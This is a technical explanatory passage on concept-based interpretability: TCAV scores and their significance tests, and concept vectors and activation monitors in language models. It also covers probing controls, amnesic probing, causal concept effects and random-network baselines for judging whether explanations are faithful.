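In the middle expression, the analyst moves the activations a tiny distance ε along the CAV, reruns the rest of the network, and divides the change in the logit by ε. The expression on the right gives the same number with less computation. The analyst takes the gradient of the logit with respect to the activations, multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the CAV, and adds up the results. As Li explains, the sign of the sensitivity depends only on the angle between the gradient and the CAV. It is positive if the angle is less than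 90 degrees and negative if the angle is more.

The TCAV score summarises the sensitivities of all the inputs that carry the class label:

TCAV score = (number of inputs in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in the class)

Suppose the layer has only two neurons. The striped pictures have average activations of (3, 1) and the random pictures (1, 1). The difference between the averages is (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to a length of 1. This example uses the difference instead of a trained classifier to keep the arithmetic short. A classifier would find the same direction if the activations of both sets formed round clouds of equal size and spread.

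Suppose also that the rest of the network multiplies the two activations, so the zebra logit is a1 × a2. Its gradient is (a2, a1), and the sensitivity along (1, 0) is therefore just a2. Four pictures of zebras give these results:

| Activations | Logit | Gradient | Concept sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 |
| (3, −1) | −3 | (−1, 3) | −1 |
| (1, 3) | 3 | (3, 1) | 3 |
| (3, 0.5) | 1.5 | (0.5, 3) | 0.5 |

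Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. In the first row, raising a1 from 2 to 2.1 raises the logit from 2 to 2.1, which confirms the sensitivity. In the second row, raising a1 from 3 to 3.1 lowers the logit from −3 to −3.1. The second picture has a low zebra logit, and the network may well have classified it as something else, but it is still included in the score because it is labelled "zebra".

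The score does not depend on the size of the sensitivities. If the three positive ones were 0.001 each, the score would still be 0.75. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a different measure could account for size, but they prefer to count signs because the result is easy to interpret.

Li interprets a score of 0.8 as meaning that the concept positively influences 80% of the predictions for the class. This slightly overstates what the score shows, because the score is based on what would happen if the activations moved a little further in the striped direction. It doesn't measure how striped the zebras in the pictures are, or how much of their logit is due to the stripes they already have.

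### Checking that a score is not an accident

The CAV depends on which random pictures the analyst collected. Suppose a second batch has average activations of (1, 1.5) instead of (1, 1). The difference is now (2, −0.5), and the CAV is about (0.97, −0.24). The sensitivities of the four zebras become roughly 0.49, −1.70, 2.67 and −0.24, and the score falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

A CAV made entirely from random pictures can also get a high score. If the analyst uses one random batch as the concept and another as the counterexamples, the CAV might point along (0, 1). The sensitivity is then a1, which is positive for all four zebras, so the score is 1. Swapping the two batches would reverse the vector and give a score of 0. Over many pairs of random batches, high and low scores balance out, and the average is 0.5.

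Kim and colleagues based their significance test on this figure. They train many CAVs for the same concept, typically 500, each against a different batch of random pictures. A meaningful concept should give similar scores every time. They then apply a two-sided t-test, which compares the distance between the average score and 0.5 with the amount of variation between runs:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of runs)

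If 500 runs have an average score of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.2, then t is about 28, whereas chance alone rarely produces a value above 2 or below −2. The test is two-sided because a score consistently below 0.5 also matters, as it shows that the concept pushes the network away from the class. Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter when there are several hypotheses. They divide the permitted rate of false alarms by 2, which lowers it from the usual 5% to 2.5%. They discard any CAV that fails. Passing shows only that an effect is consistent, since with so many runs even an average of 0.53 would pass.

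The test ruled out at least one suspicious result, a high score for the concept "dotted" for the zebra class at one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet. The scores varied too much between runs to pass, and among the CAVs that did pass, "striped" was always the most important concept for that class.

Li describes a variant that measures the baseline instead of assuming it is 0.5. The analyst computes the concept's scores against at least 10 random sets, computes the same number of scores with random pictures in place of the concept's pictures, and compares the two groups with the t-test. Li's example tests concepts for the zebra class in the classifier Inception V3, using 50 pictures per set and 10 random sets. "Striped" and "zigzagged" passed the t-test, and "dotted" did not.

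### Comparing related concepts

The result for "zigzagged" is hard to interpret. The network might respond to zigzags themselves, or the zigzag CAV might point in nearly the same direction as the one for stripes. Kim and colleagues expected this problem, since the CAVs of related concepts such as brown hair and black hair are often far from perpendicular. Their solution is the relative CAV, for which the analyst trains the classifier to separate two concepts from each other instead of separating one concept from random pictures. With three textures, the analyst trains a classifier for each one, using the other two together as counterexamples.

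A relative score measures a concept against another concept instead of against random pictures. Suppose that dotted pictures have average activations of (1, 3) in the two-neuron network. The CAV for dots against random pictures is (0, 1), which gives dots a score of 1 for the four zebras, while stripes scored 0.75. The relative CAV for stripes against dots points along (2, −2), or about (0.71, −0.71) when scaled to length 1. The sensitivities are then −0.71, −2.83, 1.41 and −1.77. Only one of them is positive, so the relative score is 0.25.

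Stripes raise the zebra logit for three of the four pictures, so they are not evidence against a zebra here, even though replacing dots with stripes would lower the logit for three of the four. Anyone who reports a relative score therefore has to name the alternative concept. This applies to many of the results in the 2018 paper, which used relative CAVs to compare textures in zebras and diagnostic signs in photographs of the retina.

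### The experiments of 2018

Kim and colleagues first checked whether their CAVs matched the intended concepts. They ranked new pictures by how closely their activations aligned with a CAV. The top three pictures of stripes for a "CEO" CAV were pinstripes, and the top three pictures of neckties for a "model women" CAV showed women wearing neckties. They also adjusted a random image until it matched a CAV as strongly as possible, and the resulting patterns resembled knitted fabric or particular breeds of dog, as intended. The pinstripe result is encouraging, but it also shows that a concept defined by pictures of chief executives includes their clothes.

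The main results concerned GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers widely used at the time. Many results matched common sense, such as the importance of the concept "red" for fire engines and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. Others pointed to social bias, with the concept "female" highly relevant to the class "apron" and a racial concept relevant to "ping-pong ball". The networks had not learned to predict any of these concepts as labels.

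Plausible results like these are weak evidence when nobody knows what the network relies on. Kim and colleagues therefore built a test case in which they could roughly find out. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each one. They then trained four networks on versions of this data whose captions varied in reliability. In the most reliable version, every picture of a cab contained the word "cab". In a noisier version, 30% of the pictures had a random word such as "rabbit" instead. Each network could learn to use the image, the caption or both.

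The researchers tested each network on pictures without captions to see whether it had learned to rely on the picture or the caption. Its accuracy would fall only if it relied on the caption. They made one CAV from ordinary pictures of the class and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels, and compared the TCAV scores with the test results.

For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, the balance varied between networks. As the captions became less reliable, the networks did better on pictures without captions, and the TCAV score for the picture rose too. This is good evidence that the scores can track what a network relies on, but it comes from four small-scale cases with two concepts that are easy to tell apart, and accuracy without captions is only an approximate measure of that reliance.

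Kim and colleagues then tested whether people could get the same information from saliency maps. A saliency map is a local explanation that highlights the pixels to which a class logit is most sensitive. They recruited 50 people through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw maps from a single network and did six tasks, which covered the three classes and two kinds of map. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their maps and rated, on a scale of 10, how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

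The saliency maps led participants to the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Participants were also about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. That is a poor result for saliency maps, but it isn't a direct comparison with TCAV, because the participants never saw TCAV scores. The study compared people's reading of one method with the calculated output of another. People might also misread a TCAV score of 0.75, for example by taking it as the size of an effect.

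The medical experiment used a model much like the hospital's, with grades from 0 (no diabetic disease) to 4 (the most severe form). For grade 4, TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors associate with that grade and low for a sign with no diagnostic value. For grade 1, the model was also sensitive to a type of aneurysm that is more common at grade 2. This fits a known error, in which the model often gave grade 2 to patients whose correct grade was 1. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less importance for grade 1.

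This is probably the best example of what TCAV is for. The hospital can see from the error rate alone that the model overrates mild cases, and TCAV gives it a possible reason in terms a doctor can discuss. That reason is unconfirmed, because nobody changed the model's response to the aneurysms to see whether the errors went away.

### What customisation makes possible

In the medical case, the researchers tested signs that doctors already use for diagnosis, such as aneurysms. Methods that score a model's inputs can't test these signs in images, because the inputs are pixels and no single pixel represents an aneurysm. Network Dissection could test for aneurysms only if someone had outlined them in its image set.

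The examples can be easy to collect. To study how a network recognises dumbbells, Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures for each concept from an image search engine. The concept "arms" was more important than the others they tried. Earlier researchers had generated an image to show the features such a network associates with dumbbells and noticed that it included an arm holding the dumbbell, an observation that TCAV quantified.

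PAIR applies the method to text, using a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. To define the concept "acting", the analyst searches the data for the words "acting", "actor" and "actress" and saves the 28 matching sentences. The concept scores about 0.91 for positive reviews. Sentences that mention music give no significant result.

The same tutorial uses a relative CAV to look for gender bias. The analyst takes the sentences that contain "actor", makes copies with "actress" in its place, and trains the classifier to separate the two sets. The paired sentences differ in only one word, so the vector can capture little else. The result was not significant, and PAIR concludes that the model doesn't seem to be sensitive to the difference. A non-significant result is weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests, because a test on a small set of examples can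 easily miss a small effect.

It is harder to find examples that show only the intended concept than to find examples that show it at all. PAIR gives a hypothetical case in which every review that mentions music happens to be glowing. The "music" concept would then get a high score for positive reviews because its examples are full of praise, even if the classifier ignores music. PAIR recommends at least 15 examples, while Li recommends more than 50 pictures per set and warns that an abstract concept such as "happiness" needs more. A larger set helps if the unwanted features vary from one example to the next, but not if every example shares the same one, as the glowing reviews do.

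### Concept vectors in language models

A language model differs from an image classifier in two ways that affect the method. Its input is a series of tokens (words or parts of words), and each layer produces a separate activation vector for each token. Its output is text, so there is no short list of classes to explain. An analyst could still compute a TCAV score for the logit of one possible next word. Recent research has instead kept the first half of TCAV, which turns examples into a vector, and found other uses for that vector.

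The method for finding a concept vector has barely changed since TCAV. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), the concept set consists of prompts labeled 1 if they contain the concept and 0 if they don't. One way to get the vector is to train a linear classifier on the activations and take the vector normal to its boundary, exactly as in TCAV. Another is to subtract the average activations of one group from those of the other, as in the two-neuron example.

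Researchers can now produce the examples by writing an instruction that brings out the concept, instead of collecting them. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) start with 400 general statements such as "Life is what you make of it" and ask the model what it thinks of each one. For half of the prompts, they first tell the model to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. The difference between the two halves gives a vector for that fear.

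These contrasting prompts are more closely matched than striped pictures and random ones, because both halves use the same kind of question about the same kind of statement. They also make it easy to define hundreds of concepts. But the analyst no longer chooses examples that people can check for the concept. The instruction produces whatever the model associates with fear of marriage, including any stereotypes. The presence of an instruction is also a difference between the halves.

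The largest study of this kind is *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) by Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Boix-Adserà, which *Science* published in February 2026. It covers 512 concepts in five groups: fears, experts, moods, favourite places and personas (MIT News, *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*). Examples include the mathematician Ada Lovelace, a fear of buttons and a liking for Boston. For the concept "conspiracy theorist", the researchers used 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones.

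To extract the vectors, they used a Recursive Feature Machine. This is a predictor that learns to guess the label of a prompt from its activations and, in the process, learns which directions in the activations matter for the guess. It works in rounds. In each round, it fits a flexible predictor that compares a new activation vector with the known ones. It then computes the gradient g of the prediction at each example, and from these gradients the matrix:

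M = the average of g gᵀ over all the examples

Here g gᵀ is the table of the products of every pair of entries in g. The next round uses M to give more weight to the directions in which the predictions changed most. After the last round, the concept vector is the main direction of M, called its top eigenvector.

Multiplying each gradient by itself keeps opposite slopes from cancelling. Suppose three examples have the gradients (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1). Their plain average is (0, 0.33), which hides the first direction. The matrix M has 2.67 for the first direction and 0.33 for the second, so its main direction is (1, 0). Squaring also loses the sign, so *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, which uses the same technique, turns each vector to point towards the prompts that contain the concept. These gradients come from the predictor that the researchers trained, whereas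 TCAV uses the gradient of the model being explained.

The labels can be ratings on a scale instead of yes or no. Beaglehole and colleagues also gave the method product reviews with customers' ratings from 1 to 5, and obtained a single vector for how favourable a review is.

The result can depend heavily on which token's activations the researchers record. Davarmanesh and colleagues kept the prompts and the extraction method fixed and compared four tokens that come at the end of every prompt. They counted a concept as successful if adding its vector to the activations made the model's answers express it. On an 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1, one token succeeded for about 75% of the fears, and the other three for only 9% to 12%. For moods, that same token was the worst of the four, at about 73%, while another reached 99%.

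They then chose a token at each layer based on how strongly that token drew on the words of the instruction. This raised the share of successful concepts from 49% to 78%, and further changes raised it to about 95%. So when a concept seems to be missing from a language model, researchers may have recorded the wrong activations.

One use of such vectors is monitoring, in which a small predictor reads the model's activations and raises an alarm if they indicate, for example, toxic content. Beaglehole and colleagues compared such predictors with the more obvious approach of asking a language model to judge the text. The first version of their paper reports these F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3:

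| Content to detect | Best predictor on Llama's activations | Llama asked directly | GPT-4o asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (AgentHarm data) | 0.850 | 0.426 | 0.127 |
| Toxic (ToxicChat data) | 0.754 | 0.588 | 0.544 |
| Untruthful (TruthGen data) | 0.909 | 0.892 | 0.899 |

The activations gave much better results for harmful and toxic content, but hardly any advantage for untruthful answers. The first column slightly overstates performance, because it shows the best of several predictors on each test. A model trained specifically for the toxicity data did a little better, at 0.772. All the language models date from 2024, so the table is only weak evidence of how well a current model would judge the same texts.

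The researchers also tried plain linear regression, combining its results across layers, and got scores of 0.825, 0.754 and 0.906. The kind of linear predictor that TCAV trains for each concept was therefore nearly as good as the more elaborate predictor at detecting these three.

Monitoring and extraction both require the model's activations. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), the researchers could not test their approach on closed commercial models such as Claude, and worked with open ones such as Llama and DeepSeek.

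A successful monitor doesn't show that the model uses the concept to choose its words. Beaglehole and colleagues point out that the direction that best separates two groups of activations can differ from the direction that would turn one group into the other. For instance, English and Chinese texts are easy to tell apart, but there is no obvious reason why the vector that separates them should have anything to do with translation. TCAV addresses this by measuring how the model's logit responds to the vector, which a monitor doesn't do.

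## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) points out that researchers often confuse the two. It gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

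An explanation can help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting parts of the text. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong, so the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Users will still make better decisions with the system than without it, because they will tend to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights.

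They therefore recommend testing faithfulness without using people's opinions of an explanation or the correct answers to the model's task. Anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model. Correct answers are unsuitable because, when a model makes a mistake, a faithful explanation should describe the mistake. By this standard, Kim and colleagues' finding that "red" is important for fire engines shows that TCAV's results are plausible, but is weak evidence that those results are faithful.

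It is harder to say what a test should use instead, because nobody has a list of the model's true reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests depend on three assumptions, none of which holds in general:

- *Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.* The earlier models f = x1 and f = x2, which agree whenever the two inputs are equal, are a counterexample.
- *A model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs reasons similarly about them.* One counterexample is enough to show that an explanation method violates this, but proving that a method satisfies it could mean checking every possible input.
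- *The parts of an input contribute independently.* This is false for the model that multiplies its inputs.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some inputs but not others.

Faithfulness also differs from concept alignment, which is how closely a concept vector tracks the concept it is named after, although some papers use "faithfulness" for both. Suppose the vector an analyst calls "striped" actually tracks T-shirts. The analyst may be right that the logit rises along this vector but would be wrong to say that it rises with stripes.

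### How much of the output the concepts account for

An explanation can be true as far as it goes and still leave out most of what the model does. Completeness is the degree to which an explanation accounts for the model's output. Kůr and colleagues prove guarantees about it for methods that have both an encoder, which turns a layer's activations into concept values, and a decoder, which turns those values back into activations. They compare three errors, each averaged over the inputs as a root mean square:

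- The reconstruction error is the distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones.
- The fidelity error is the difference between the model's original output and its output when it runs on the rebuilt activations.
- The completeness error is the smallest error that any function could achieve when predicting the original output from the concept values.

They prove that:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

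Here L is an upper limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the activations. The left-hand inequality holds because decoding the concept values and running the rest of the network is one way to predict the output, so the best way must do at least as well.

In the invented network used earlier, the zebra logit was 1.5 × a1 − 0.5 × a2. Suppose a method keeps a1 as its only concept and its decoder always fills in 0 for a2. The inputs (2, 1) and (2, −1) have logits of 2.5 and 3.5, but both are reconstructed as (2, 0), which has a logit of 3. The reconstruction error is 1 and the fidelity error is 0.5. The completeness error is also 0.5, because the two inputs have the same concept value and 3 is the best single guess for both. L is the length of the weight vector, √(1.5² + 0.5²), or about 1.58, so the theorem's upper bound on the fidelity error is about 1.58, well above the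 actual 0.5.

Methods that give each concept a contribution to the output can offer another guarantee. If the decoder and the rest of the network only compute weighted sums and add constants, the contributions plus a fixed baseline equal the output from the rebuilt activations. Any gap from the original output is then the fidelity error. In the example, a1 contributes 3, which misses each original logit by 0.5. If the decoder or the rest of the network is more complicated, the guarantee is weaker because the contributions may not add up.

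Kůr and colleagues checked how tight these limits are on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Just before the final layer, the actual fidelity error was about a quarter of the limit, and one stage earlier it was about a tenth. With a nonlinear decoder, the limit on the error in the contributions was correct but hundreds or thousands of times too large, which makes it almost useless to an analyst.

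The guarantees cover methods that rebuild the activations, such as clustering, but not TCAV, which has no decoder. They also don't ensure that the concepts are meaningful. If an encoder rotated the activations at random and a decoder rotated them back, all three errors would be 0, but nobody could interpret the resulting concepts.

### From reading a concept to using it

If a probe can predict a concept from a model's activations, it is tempting to conclude that the model uses the concept. The argument has three premises:

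1. A probe predicts the concept accurately from the activations.
2. If a probe can do this, the activations encode the concept.
3. If the activations encode the concept, the rest of the model uses it.

The probe's accuracy is a measurement, so the doubts concern the other two premises. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined whether accuracy shows that the activations encode the concept, since a probe might have learned the task by itself. They trained probes to label parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45. If "dog" received the label for a verb, it kept that label wherever it appeared. These labels have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can only learn them by memorising words one at a time. The difference between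 the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network's accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo because that network does nearly as well on arbitrary labels. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but it was less selective on the first layer (26.0 and 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that individual words are easier to recognise from it.

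However, low selectivity doesn't show that the activations lack the concept. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. Each label depends on the word, and activations usually identify the word, so they contain some information about the label.

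Researchers still use control tasks, which assign each word a random label and keep that label wherever the word appears. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes them as assigning random labels to inputs, but the test is demanding only because each word's label is fixed. If every occurrence of a word had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on the control task with new text, and any probe that beat chance on the real task would look selective.

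*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether an activation from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the answer when researchers insert it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

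Even if the activations encode a concept, the model may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one set of training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help the models choose an answer. A probe still predicted tense from one model's activations with 82.79% accuracy, where guessing would have given 50%. The accuracy was 82.93% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

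Most of this information came from the word embeddings, lists of numbers for each word that had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the two accuracies fell to about 63% and 64%. Both are still above chance, so the models also learned something about tense during their own training.

They then built an artificial task in which nothing came from earlier training. Each input was a pair of strings of the letters a and b, and the correct answer depended only on whether both began with the same letter. They inserted a c into half of the strings at random, and a probe could detect it well above chance even though it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller models encoded less of this useless information. Ravichander and colleagues infer that failing to find a property with a probe can be more informative than finding it.

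### Removing a concept to see whether it matters

A more direct way to test use is to remove the concept from the activations and see what the model does. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses.
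3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it is at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

Removing anything can do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions. They first tested BERT on words it could see:

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After random removal | After removing the property |
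|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |

A model does not necessarily use all the information it encodes. The clearest example is information about whether a word starts a phrase. A probe can predict this accurately from the model's representations, but removing the information does not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing the property, although six is a small sample.

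The result for grammatical relations is much less clear. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful. When BERT had to predict words it couldn't see, removing either the grammatical or the random directions reduced accuracy from 57.0% to 4.7%. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, if removing a property does no more harm than removing random directions, the result is not evidence that the model uses that property.

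Removing a property can also remove other information that goes along with it. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained only its last step. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for detailed parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations. Removing grammatical relations had evidently destroyed other information too.

Even when the removal does no damage, the model may still use the property, because the procedure removes only what a linear classifier can find and tests only the layers after the removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end.

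### From sensitivity to reliance

TCAV goes further than a probe because it measures how the class logit responds to a tiny change along the concept vector (CAV). A high score shows that the model relies on stripes only if the CAV represents stripes and the effect of a tiny change in stripes indicates the effect of removing them. The second condition can fail even with a perfect CAV, because tiny and large changes can have very different effects.

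Suppose a1 measures stripes, the CAV points along a1, the zebra logit is min(a1, 1), and every zebra picture has a1 = 2. Because a1 is well above 1, the logit is saturated, and changing a1 slightly leaves it at 1. Every concept sensitivity is therefore 0, and so is the TCAV score, even though setting a1 to 0 would lower the logit to 0. An ordinary network can easily behave like this, since min(a1, 1) equals 1 − max(0, 1 − a1), and max(0, x) is one of the most common operations in neural networks.

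TCAV counts only positive sensitivities, so it treats a sensitivity of 0 like a negative one. An analyst who compares the resulting score of 0 with 0.5 would conclude that stripes consistently push the network away from "zebra". The variant Li describes avoids this mistake, because random CAVs would also score 0 and the analyst would see no difference. But the analyst would still not learn that the logit depends on stripes.

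The opposite error is also possible. If the logit is a1 + a2 and no zebra picture has any stripes by this measure, the score is 1, but removing stripes changes nothing:

| Logit | a1 in every picture | Concept sensitivity | TCAV score | Change in logit when a1 is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(a1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| min(a1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| a1 + a2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To measure the effect of removing stripes, we have to decide which value of a1 means "no stripes". Suppose pictures of plain horses have a1 = 1.2 in this layer. Lowering a zebra's a1 from 2 to 1.2 leaves the saturated logit at 1, so stripes don't help the model separate zebras from horses, even though setting a1 to 0 has a large effect. Real pictures might also never produce a value of 0, and then the test would have the same weakness as shuffling inputs into impossible combinations.

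### The causal effect of a concept

Another option is to change the concept in the picture itself. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines the effect of a concept C on a model's output f(I) for an image I as:

CaCE = the average of f(I) under do(C = 1) − the average of f(I) under do(C = 0)

The notation do(C = 1) means that someone intervenes to put the concept into the picture, instead of selecting pictures that already contain it. For a concept with several values, such as colour, the method compares each other value with a chosen base value.

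Comparing existing pictures with and without stripes can give a very different answer from adding or removing the stripes. Suppose a model's zebra logit is 2 if the picture shows grass and 0 if it doesn't, whatever the animal looks like. If 90% of striped animals and 10% of plain ones stand on grass, the average logits are 1.8 and 0.2, so stripes seem to have an effect of 1.6. But adding or removing stripes without changing the background never changes the logit, so the CaCE is 0. In the saturated example, adding stripes that raise a1 from 0 to 2 gives the correct effect of 1.

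CaCE needs nothing from the model except its outputs, but it does need a way to generate the same picture with and without the concept. This is easy for computer-drawn shapes. For photographs, the analyst may need another trained model to edit the pictures. If that model also changes the lighting whenever it adds stripes, the measured effect of stripes will include the effect of the lighting. CaCE also averages the effect over many pictures, so opposite effects on different pictures can cancel out, as they can in partial dependence.

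CEBaB, a benchmark published in 2022, contains restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one aspect, such as the food or the service, while keeping the rest the same. Researchers can run a model on both versions and compare the actual change in its output with the change that an explanation method estimated. The actual change is a good reference for judging the estimate, but people have to write new examples for every new concept.

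### Whether an explanation must be wrong somewhere

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin doubts that any explanation of this kind can be fully faithful. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched everything the model computes would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must therefore misrepresent the model for some inputs. Since a doctor or judge can't tell which inputs these are, she recommends using an interpretable model from the start. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it must deviate from the model's reasoning for some inputs.

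This argument works well against surrogate models. The surrogate tree gives an answer for every loan application, and for 5,000 of them its answer differs from the network's. But an explanation can leave information out without being false. For example, in the model that multiplies two inputs of +1 or −1, reversing the sign of x1 always reverses the sign of the output. This is also true of the model f = x1, so the statement isn't enough to reconstruct the multiplying model, but it is correct for every input.

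Many post hoc explanations are partial statements of this kind. A TCAV score measures only how often a tiny step along a certain vector would raise the logit. The analyst can calculate this exactly, and it doesn't describe what the network predicts for any one picture. So Rudin's conclusion follows only for explanations meant to imitate the whole model.

Her practical advice is harder to dismiss. A judge may learn, correctly, that earlier convictions raise a defendant's risk score, but not that the defendant's address raises it too. If the judge has to check every reason for a decision, a true but partial explanation is not enough. An interpretable model would be better for this purpose, provided it is interpretable, which Jacovi and Goldberg warn also needs testing. Many people treated attention mechanisms, which weight some words more than others in a language model, as explanations in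 themselves until later studies cast doubt on this.

### Tests with known answers and untrained networks

To test faithfulness properly, researchers need something to compare an explanation with. One approach is to plant a feature in the training data whose usefulness for the task they know, as Kim and colleagues did with captions and Ravichander and colleagues did with the letter c. But researchers can't control what the network learns from that data. They know that the c is useless for the task, but they have to assume that the model's answers don't depend on it. A method may also work for simple planted features and fail for subtler ones.

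A different approach is to run the same explanation method on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made so many comparisons that some succeeded by chance and didn't correct for this.

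The paper argues that explanation methods for AI have similar problems. Saliency maps can look plausible after someone replaces a network's trained parameters with random ones, and sparse autoencoders can find features in random networks that seem meaningful. To guard against this, it proposes the following test:

1. Run the method on the trained network and record a measure of success, such as a probe's accuracy.
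2. Give the same network random parameters, run the method again, and record the same measure.
3. Repeat this with B different random networks.
4. Calculate p = (1 + the number of random networks that did at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. p can fall below the threshold with as few as 20 random networks, but only if none of them does as well as the trained one.

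The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each. For the first, they trained probes on BERT's activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. In the second task, identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly outperformed the random networks. The third was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small language model. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. When the embeddings were passed through random layers, this fell to about 38%. The final trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was small but highly statistically significant.

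The activations may still contain the information despite these results. A random network scrambles its input without necessarily destroying it, so a probe may still recognise words such as "terrible". The test measures how much the trained layers add to what was already in the input. In the film-review test, the later layers showed an upward trend, so they may well add something that 1,000 sentences were too few to confirm.

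Random networks are a good test of whether a network has learned something, but a less direct test of faithfulness. Suppose an untrained network computes its "zebra" logit as a weighted sum of activations, with random weights u. The concept sensitivity is then u · v for every picture, where v is the CAV. If striped pictures produce consistently different activations from random ones, v will barely change between batches, and the TCAV score will usually be 1 in every run or 0 in every run. Either result passes Kim and colleagues' significance test and is faithful, because the logit does change in that way along v. But neither result shows that the network has learned anything about zebras. Still, if a method gives nearly the same explanation for the trained network and for random ones, it can hardly be describing what the trained network computes.

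*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the comparison with random networks as a minimum requirement. The larger problem it raises is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence. In its simplest example, a model copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two internal units, A and B. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. An analyst who switches off B sees no change in the output and concludes that A alone determines it. Another analyst switches off A and concludes the same about B. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help to choose between them.

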